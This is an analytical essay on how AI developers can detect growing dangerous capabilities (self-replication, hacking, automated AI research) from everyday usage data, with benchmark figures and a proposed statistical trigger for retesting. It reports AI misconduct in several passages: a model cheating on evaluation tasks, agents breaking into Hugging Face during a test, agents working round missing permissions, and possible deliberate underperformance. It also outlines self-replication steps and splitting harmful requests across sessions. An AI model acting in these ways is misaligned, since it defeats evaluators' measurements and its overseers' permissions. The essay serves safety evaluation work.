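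Even the growth rate didn't carry over to driving. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. Hazardous computer tasks are probably more like the faster-growing tasks, and hacking horizons grow about as fast as software ones. But METR's comparison didn't include tests of dangerous capabilities. It also used mostly benchmarks, which are easy to score and therefore easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen.

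One missing skill can hold back a whole field. The developers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. An agent trying to open accounts for itself on ordinary websites might have failed for the same reason, however good its code was. Once a developer fixed the clicks, that agent could have improved very suddenly, without any comparable jump in its coding. (METR doubts that clicks explain the poor results on WebArena, the other benchmark, where agents could read the page's underlying structure.)

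Human time is also hard to replace with something easier to collect. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and o1's chance of completing it. Session length is not a substitute either, because it depends on how much users trust the AI.

### Tests of self-replication

AISI's RepliBench benchmark, published in 2025, directly tests whether models could copy themselves. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four parts of that ability: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models AISI tested. In 15 of the 20 families, it had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families.

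AISI concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models could set up rented cloud servers and copy model weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running for long.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Time horizons grew at least tenfold over two years in the same period. Anyone following general progress would therefore have expected replication skills to improve, but the fact that both rose is weak evidence of a specific link.

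The parts that models found hard are more informative. In 2025, models could already rent a server and install software on it, which are ordinary jobs for a coding agent. Keeping a service running for weeks is also ordinary work, so a company could see its assistant get better at it. But customers rarely ask a coding assistant to get past an identity check, so its success rate would be almost no evidence of whether it could do that.

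A model with a 60% success rate on separate tasks could also replicate itself less than 60% of the time. If it succeeded at each of the four parts 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four in 13% of attempts. The chance could be much lower against a real company's defences, though a system that could keep trying would need to succeed only once.

### When everyday work is AI research

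Most companies can use success on everyday tasks only as an indirect sign of dangerous autonomy, but an AI developer can sometimes measure the hazard directly by recording how well its agents do the company's own research.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were giving agents harder tasks, and the agents were succeeding more often. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

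*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, which show that agents were much better at some parts of the research than others. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

If one part of the work stays slow, it limits how much the rest can speed up research. Suppose coding takes up a share $f$ of a researcher's time and an agent makes it $k$ times as fast. The researcher's overall speed-up is

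$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If coding takes up half of an AI researcher's time and becomes ten times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Kwa, first author of the time-horizon paper, makes a similar argument about the growth in code at Anthropic, and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Success on coding tasks could therefore approach 100% while AI research speeds up only moderately. Research could speed up much more later, once agents learn to do the other half of the work.

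To check whether AI is speeding up the research that produces new models, Anthropic also looks at the results of that research. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model in April 2026, uses a *capability trajectory*, which tracks how quickly the combined benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rise. If AI is speeding up the research, the scores should start rising faster. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before some date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

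METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had happened, using eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

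These numbers matter because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to them. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

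A capability trajectory is a slow alarm. A developer needs scores from several new models before it can tell that the line has become steeper, and by then AI has already been speeding up the research for some time. Outsiders have to wait longer still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

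Success on research tasks should move earlier, and by more. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they find better methods. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, and they get harder to find. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with that estimate, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's impressions, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly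 because of its size and the way it framed the questions.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate based on its models' ratings instead. According to the estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This comes closer to measuring the hazard than any customer's success rate does. But models' ratings can be too generous. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since people may hand over the easiest parts first.

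The 26% also can't explain a doubling of progress by itself. If it is a share of the time people would have needed, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI really has caused most of a twofold acceleration, much of its effect must come from helping with work that people still lead, which a developer would miss if it counted only the work its agents led.

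### Judgement and messy work

Research also involves judging what is worth doing, and success on long, well-defined tasks doesn't seem to predict that judgment well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder.

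Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam compared 80% time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own software problems, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own researchers would take, the same effect could shrink a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to seven-fold.

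Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, which familiarity with the code can't easily explain. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback, but improved at them about as fast as at tidy ones. OpenAI's data cover only a few months and may be noisy. But if the difference lasts, growth rates don't carry over from benchmarks to real research as well as they did between benchmarks in METR's comparison. Records of everyday research would then be a better guide to this hazard than a dedicated test of tidy problems.

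### Able and willing

A system that can copy itself or seize resources won't necessarily try. Someone would have to tell it to, or it would have to try unprompted. But companies are asking their systems to automate AI research, so for that hazard ability matters more than willingness.

Testers can have trouble separating the two. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. R&D World reports that the result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

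| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. It would be equally wrong to treat every successful cheat as proof that the model could do a week's work without cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

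Everyday success rates have the same problem, because a customer who checks only whether the tests pass will count a cheat as a success, while one who reads the code may not.

Some improvements could affect both ability and willingness. In the sample Kwa and colleagues examined, o1 failed most often by giving up too early, so a developer has good reason to train an agent to persist. On ordinary work, persistence means trying another way to install a program when the first one fails. When the obstacle is a missing permission, the same habit could lead the agent to look for a way round it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents used their abilities against another organisation to pursue a goal in a test. A company can look for this tendency by scoring each long task both for whether the agent finished the job and for whether it stayed within its permissions.

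## When can a dangerous capability grow unseen in everyday use?

Suppose that by autumn, users keep 97% of the changes the company's coding assistant makes. That rate can barely rise further, so it would look about the same whether the assistant's hacking ability had grown a lot or not at all. A dangerous capability can also go unnoticed as it grows because nobody asks for it, because safeguards stop the requests that would reveal it from reaching the model, or because ordinary users put in far less effort than an attacker would.

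### Work that has become too easy

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on a common job for a coding agent, repairing a failed call to another program and fetching the right data. The call might have failed because a login expired, for example. On single jobs, 18 of the 19 models succeeded 88% to 97% of the time.

Wan and colleagues also tested models on longer workflows of up to 20 linked jobs, and had every model try every task five times. The share of tasks a model completed at least once ranged only from 85% to 92%, but the share it completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. If customers retry until something works, a company that records only whether they eventually succeeded would hardly notice the difference between the best and worst of these models.

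Saturation on one kind of work can also hide differences on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the top five coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench, the collection of real bug fixes, but differed by up to 9.1 points on a test of reasoning.

A company can learn more from a nearly saturated measure by tracking the failure rate. A rise in success from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the failures and, in the test-theory formula with $a = 1$, takes about as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 75%. Tracking failures stops helping once the remaining ones have nothing to do with the assistant. If customers discard 2% of good edits because they have changed their minds, the success rate can't pass 98%. Epoch AI makes the same point about benchmarks, which can be saturated well below 100% if some of their questions are faulty.

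After that, the company needs harder tasks. Wan and colleagues made theirs harder by lengthening the workflows. Average success fell from 93% on single jobs to 74% on workflows of 20 jobs, excluding some workflows that no model completed.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Small gains matter even when success rates are already high, because a long attack can depend on every step succeeding. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If every step must succeed, each independently with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability $p^{32}$.

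| Reliability per step | Success over 32 steps | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | about 14 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

A customer whose jobs take one step would see success rise from 95% to 99%, a gain that a slightly easier month of work could also produce. Meanwhile, the attack's chance of success would rise by 53 percentage points.

The last column comes from solving $p^H = s$ for the number of steps $H$, where $s$ is the success rate we want:

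$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this result to argue that progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows very fast. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the chain of steps a model can finish about ten times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to time. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. The paper calls the evidence for this pattern only suggestive.

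Real agents often break the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. In the study by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single jobs. If jobs succeeded independently, it would complete 35% of 20-job workflows, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final answer and the earlier steps it depended on. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the early jobs in a workflow can usually handle the later ones too.

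Dependence between steps can also make long tasks harder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment in which errors planted in a model's record of its earlier work made its later steps less accurate. It also cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents often could not recover after something went wrong and seldom noticed their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

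Some limits on a chain's success rate still hold however its steps depend on one another. A chain can't succeed more often than its weakest step, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates. With 32 steps at 95% each, overall success could be anything from 0% to 95%. At 99% each, it must lie between 68% and 99%. The same four-point gain might therefore barely help an attacker, or it might turn an attack that always fails into one that usually works, and a developer has to run the whole chain to find out which.

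### Are sudden jumps real?

The 32-step calculation also bears on a dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, at which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps might be an artifact of the chosen metric. If a test counts only answers that are exactly right, scores can jump even though the probability the model assigns to each correct word rises smoothly.

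Later work supports part of that reply. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows mathematically that scores can rise steeply while a model improves slowly, if the test requires several fields of an answer to be correct at once. In its experiments with trained models, scores jumped on tasks with several fields and rose gradually on tasks with one.

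AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a hacking range with 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, on any budget, reached 22 steps, so none of the seven models completed the attack. Claude Mythos Preview then did so in spring 2026. Counting only completed attacks would have made this look like a sudden breakthrough, although the number of steps completed had been rising for 18 months.

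Other jumps remain under a better metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model designs hundreds of times from different random starting points. One task was to add numbers longer than any the model had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to do this and a group that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden leap. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

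Something similar happened in a language model with half a billion parameters. Researchers reset its final layers in 80 different ways and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least around the level of guessing. Much of what the successful copies learned was how to give an answer in the right format, but a modest change in the training mixture had still made a skill appear.

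Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps within a single training run. They used small models with checkpoints mostly 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next word stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

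Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint could also do most of the task, which is good evidence of a real change inside the model.

These models are tiny, though, and continuing a sequence is much simpler than breaking into a network. An attack needs many separate skills, and if a model picks those up at different times, its overall hacking ability could still rise fairly smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It can also take time to tell whether a jump has happened. In May 2026, AISI could not say whether the hacking results of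 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

A sudden jump in measured capability can come from the metric or from an abrupt change in the model, and the difference matters for a system that changes every few hours. If the metric is the cause, a developer can get earlier warning by giving partial credit or counting steps. If the model itself changes abruptly, even a good measure of its output may not change until the model has the ability. Two training runs with the same data can also turn out differently, so a reassuring test of one doesn't fully cover the other.

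### Skills nobody asks for

Telemetry can't record success at a task that no user attempts. If one request in 10,000 needs a particular skill, and the assistant goes from always failing these requests to always succeeding, its overall success rate rises by 0.01 percentage points.

Deciphering old messages is a harmless example of a skill that can grow unseen in everyday use. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 message written on Napoleon's orders. The message had gone undeciphered for more than 200 years, and the model took six hours. Office work doesn't involve this kind of task, so success rates on it would not have revealed the skill, which became visible because a few enthusiasts tried old ciphers.

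An old skill can also look new when demand for it suddenly appears. Epoch AI thinks this may explain the surge in software flaws found after Mythos Preview's release.

To notice such skills, a developer has to test the system on tasks that its users don't give it. It can start by listing the abilities an attacker would need and checking which of them appear in ordinary requests. For example, a coding assistant's users will ask it to read unfamiliar programs every day, but may never ask it to hide its traces on somebody else's network. Even good usage data would therefore give the developer some help in tracking the first skill but almost none in tracking the second. Hobbyists' reports are also worth reading, because hobbyists try things that neither customers nor testers think of.

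### Requests that never reach the model

Safeguards can hide a skill even when many people ask for it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had found Claude Fable 5 could significantly help somebody trying to build a biological weapon. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it therefore blocked almost all biology queries. A *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, sent them to a less capable Claude model instead, so Anthropic's records of biology work would mostly have shown how well that model performed.

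*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble this caused for outside testers. The tester Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. It scored Fable 5 twice, first letting the weaker model answer the refused questions and then counting every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Weaker model fills in | Refusals count as failures |
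|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 93.2% | 55.6% |

The 37.6-point gap on the science questions means that Fable 5 itself left at least 37.6% of them unanswered. The overall index barely moved, so a company that watched only its average success rate would not have known that its newest model was leaving so many questions in one field unanswered.

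Besides hazardous biology work, Anthropic blocks a narrow set of AI-development tasks, including work on the systems that spread a model's training across many computers. Customers' success rates would therefore be a poor measure of some of the skills involved in automating AI research.

When a developer relaxes a safeguard, recorded success can rise without any new ability. In August, Anthropic updated the classifier that reroutes biology requests to a weaker model, cutting the number rerouted by about 85%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger model succeeds at 90% of biology requests and the weaker one at 75%. If the system first reroutes 80% of requests, recorded success is 78%. Cutting the rerouting by 85% leaves 12% rerouted and raises recorded success to 88.2%, though the stronger model is no better than before. The requests newly let through were mostly everyday questions,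 such as how to interpret a lab result, while virology and toxicology requests still went to the weaker model.

The first step in finding a capability that a safeguard hides is to record which model answered each request. This takes some care, because Claude Code recorded the switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer itself. A developer can also count how often the classifier blocks each kind of request, which at least shows where the developer can't see the stronger model's answers. To learn what those answers would have been, the developer still needs to run tests with the safeguards off.

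### Casual users and determined attackers

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in ordinary use and what it could do if someone worked to get its best performance. It overlaps with deployment overhang, but it comes more from limited effort and computing power than from limited trust. A programmer may ask once and accept a decent answer, while an attacker can leave an agent running for days.

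Ordinary users often don't use a model's full ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Among Plus subscribers, daily use rose from 7% to 24%. Users previously had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and few did. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that the typical power user gets seven times as much reasoning from a model as the typical user, measured in tokens.

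How much this matters depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual. The table shows how many points the models gained on average.

| Benchmark | Usual upper budget | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
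| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. So extra computing power can keep improving a model's hacking after it has nearly stopped improving its success at fixing software. The comparison is slightly biased against software, because testers already gave software benchmarks large token budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues could not even double the budget for SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on FrontierMath also varied a lot between models and was measured on 12 problems.

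AISI's earlier study of The Last Ones found the same thing on a full attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how many more tasks each newer generation of models could solve, counting a task only if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. On their scale, the effect of a newer generation was 0.49 for hacking tasks and 0.035 for the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. This is about the clearest case in the research of a dangerous capability growing a lot while visible gains were small. The ratio is rough, because the hacking results came from a different set of models, which included Mythos Preview, and because older models already solved most of the software tasks that any model could solve.

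A developer can look for hidden capability by running the same tasks at several token budgets and plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. Comparing the curves for two versions of a system is also useful, because the versions may do equally well on customers' short jobs but differ widely after 50 million tokens.

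### Practising the dangerous skill

A developer can also train a model directly on a hazardous skill. Whether Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview is disputed, but OpenAI certainly did with GPT-6 Cyber, the security-trained version of GPT-6 Astra. That training added about six points on ExploitGym and did not require the model to improve at ordinary programming or summarising reports. In the earlier formula, such training can raise $s_h$, the part of hazardous ability that everyday work doesn't share.

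A developer's log of training data and practice environments is a better place to look for growth in a dangerous capability than customers' success rates, because the log would show the change before any user met it. A company that rents its model has no such log and must rely on what the supplier discloses. A dangerous capability can also shrink while everyday success stays the same, for example when the developer filters hazardous text out of the training data.

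Deliberate training in a dangerous skill is easier to miss when its purpose is defensive. A developer might add thousands of exercises in finding security bugs because its customers want safer code. The developer would see slightly better code reviews and might describe the update as an improvement in quality, even though the exercises also taught the model to find weaknesses an attacker could use to break in.

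### Separate pieces

Telemetry usually scores one session at a time. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows that exchanges that are harmless on their own can add up to a capability that no single session reveals.

A dangerous capability can also grow unseen when nobody intends harm. Suppose a company lets its coding assistant hand work to a second agent that runs laboratory software and a third that buys supplies. Each agent's success rate may stay the same, yet together they can now carry out a project that none of them could manage alone.

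To notice this, the company has to test the combination with the tools and permissions it has in real use, and repeat the test when somebody connects a new tool. Looking for patterns across sessions and accounts helps detect deliberate misuse, but it requires keeping and examining more of people's data, and an attacker can spread requests across several companies' models.

A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case both its everyday record and its test results would understate what it can do.

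### When success rises and danger doesn't

The opposite mistake is to treat a rise in everyday success as a rise in danger, because several changes can increase that success while the model's own abilities stay the same.

| What changed | Size of the effect in one case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The product lets the model try again | 6 to 17 points on five benchmarks | Give the old model the same number of tries |
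| The product uses a stronger mode by default | Daily use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% of free users | Compare results within the same mode |
| A safeguard reroutes fewer harmless requests | 85% fewer reroutes in biology | Count only requests that the same model answered |
| Users became more skilled | Three to five points between newer and long-standing users | Compare users with similar experience |
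| The system stored notes on local tasks | 1.6 times the success rate for Mistral Large on repeated bank requests | Run it without the notes |
| The work became easier | Depends on the mix of tasks | Apply the old mix to both periods |

The figures in the first row come from McFadyen and colleagues, who let models submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. On SWE-Bench Pro, this raised scores by nearly 13 points even when models weren't told whether their answers were right. They counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates the results on some benchmarks because a user would not know which answer to keep. This way of counting did not affect the SWE-Bench Pro result, since models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. A maker of programming tools could therefore give its customers much better results just by having the model check its work and try again.

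Not all of these are completely false alarms. A skilled attacker could already have written a program to make the old model retry, so the most that anyone can do with the model hasn't changed. But the product now gives that ability to novices who couldn't have written the program. A stronger default mode has the same effect. Better-informed users and notes about one bank's procedures are much less worrying, as long as the notes don't include attack methods.

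The company can separate the model's effect from the product's by running the same saved tasks on all four combinations of the old and new model with the old and new product.

| | January's product | March's product |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 65% | 74% |
| March's model | 66% | 75% |

Here the product accounts for nine of the ten points, and the model has hardly improved at this work. The company should test all four combinations of model and product, because a new product may help only the new model. If January's model had scored 65% in both products, and March's model 66% in the old one and 75% in the new one, neither change alone would explain the rise. March's model would have become able to use the new product's extra tries or tools, and it might be able to use them for hacking too.

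## Can everyday success be used to decide when to test again?

A company can't run a two-week hacking test on every version of an assistant that changes every five hours. It needs a *reassessment trigger*, an observation chosen in advance that requires the company to repeat its dangerous-capability tests. A rise in everyday success could serve as one, although easy tasks, safeguards and users' habits can all hide a growing ability. Its usefulness depends on how many jumps in dangerous capabilities it would catch, and on what the company does when nothing sets it off.

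### What starts a new assessment today

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it decides that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

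Comparing a model with those already analysed makes sense for a system that improves in small steps, because if each update were compared only with the one before, many small gains could add up to a large one without triggering an assessment. But the policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, and its timing rules don't mention customers' success rates.

Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic used to repeat its evaluations every three months. It once finished three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The old policy also required tests to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

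OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires an assessment before each new frontier model is released, and another when a major change to an existing model's deployment, such as publishing its weights, makes the old assessment out of date. Quick automated tests come first, followed by slower expert work if the tests suggest that the model has reached a threshold.

GPT-6 Astra went through a similar process. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence on the model's hacking ability in August 2026, and the company ran more evaluations after getting that evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had not yet been released, so OpenAI had no customer success rate to watch. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging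 Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the framework by mid-August.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) relies on "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company may test more often if the pace of progress makes that margin look too thin. The first version, from 2024, was more specific and aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power.)

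The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to using telemetry. Developers that sign it agree to run light tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or the tools a model can use. After release they monitor the model, for example through user feedback and privacy-preserving logs, and what they find can lead to a full assessment. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if the model's capabilities change materially because of further training, new tools or more computing power used to produce answers. A sharp rise in everyday success could be evidence of such a change, but the code doesn't list it as a trigger.

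METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft for smaller developers, makes the most direct use of ordinary ability to decide when to test. A developer sets limits for general benchmarks, such as school maths and short programs, and for tests of particular hazards that are easy to run. If a model reaches any of these limits, or has had special training on biological or chemical data, the developer must run full dangerous-capability evaluations. The developer must then repeat them for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. For the hazard of automated AI research, the draft's example of an easy-to-run test is LiveCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming problems.

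The draft sets its limits low because, as METR acknowledges, simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. The six-monthly tests are meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, which a rule based on compute can miss. Epoch AI points out that some training methods add more ability per unit of compute than others, and that reasoning training probably adds more for each extra unit. A model could therefore improve a great deal with much less than four times the compute.

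None of these five documents tells a developer to test again because its customers' success rate has risen.

### Building a trigger

Suppose the company tested its coding assistant for hacking ability in January and wants an alarm that could bring the April test forward. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

The company starts with a fixed set of 400 saved tasks, most of them harder than the average customer's request so that scores have room to rise. Some tasks fall outside its customers' usual work, because a combination of many tests predicts other abilities better than a single test does. Each week, the company runs the current version and January's version on all 400 tasks, with the same tools and token budget. It uses January's version because that is the one it tested for hacking, and because comparing with last week's version would miss a slow rise in scores.

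Both versions attempt identical tasks, so only the tasks on which they differ matter. If the current version solves $g$ tasks that January's version fails, and fails $l$ tasks that January's version solves, the gain in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{g - l}{\sqrt{g + l}}$$

Suppose $g$ is 40 and $l$ is 20, and success rises from 72% to 77%. Then $z$ is about 2.6, so the rise is unlikely to be luck. If the company had given the two versions different tasks of the same kind, the same rise would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

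Saved tasks don't cover new kinds of work that customers bring, so the company also estimates the assistant's ability from live use. It can extend the test-theory formula to allow for difficulty and for users' experience:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_w - b_k + u_j$$

Here $\theta_w$ is the assistant's ability in week $w$, $b_k$ is the difficulty of task type $k$, and $u_j$ is the advantage of users with experience level $j$. When success rises from 65% to 75%, the left-hand side rises by 0.48. If easier work accounts for 0.20 of that and more experienced users for 0.15, the assistant's ability rose by only 0.13, which on its own would raise success from 65% to about 68%.

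The company needs a steady supply of new customers to separate users' learning from the assistant's improvement. It can then compare people in their first ten sessions in March with people in their first ten sessions in January. If every customer had joined on the same day, the company couldn't tell whether the people or the assistant had got better.

Next comes a rule for raising the alarm. Factories use a method called a cumulative sum to notice when a machine is drifting, and it works here too. Each week, the company adds the new reading $z_w$ from the saved tasks to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero:

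$$C_w = \max(0,\; C_{w-1} + z_w - 0.5)$$

The alarm sounds when the total passes 2.4.

| Week | Reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.0 (alarm) |

The five weeks together look remarkable, though no single week does. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, an assistant that hasn't changed will set off this alarm in about one of every five quarters. A lasting gain of one standard error sets it off after about five weeks on average, and a lasting gain of two standard errors after about two weeks.

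Real improvement is a harder problem than chance. An assistant that trains on its users' work keeps getting better at coding, so the alarm would sound nearly every quarter and amount to another fixed schedule. The company can raise the allowance from 0.5 to cover the usual gain, so that only unusually fast improvement counts toward the alarm, but the scheduled tests then have to catch any hazard that grows at the usual pace.

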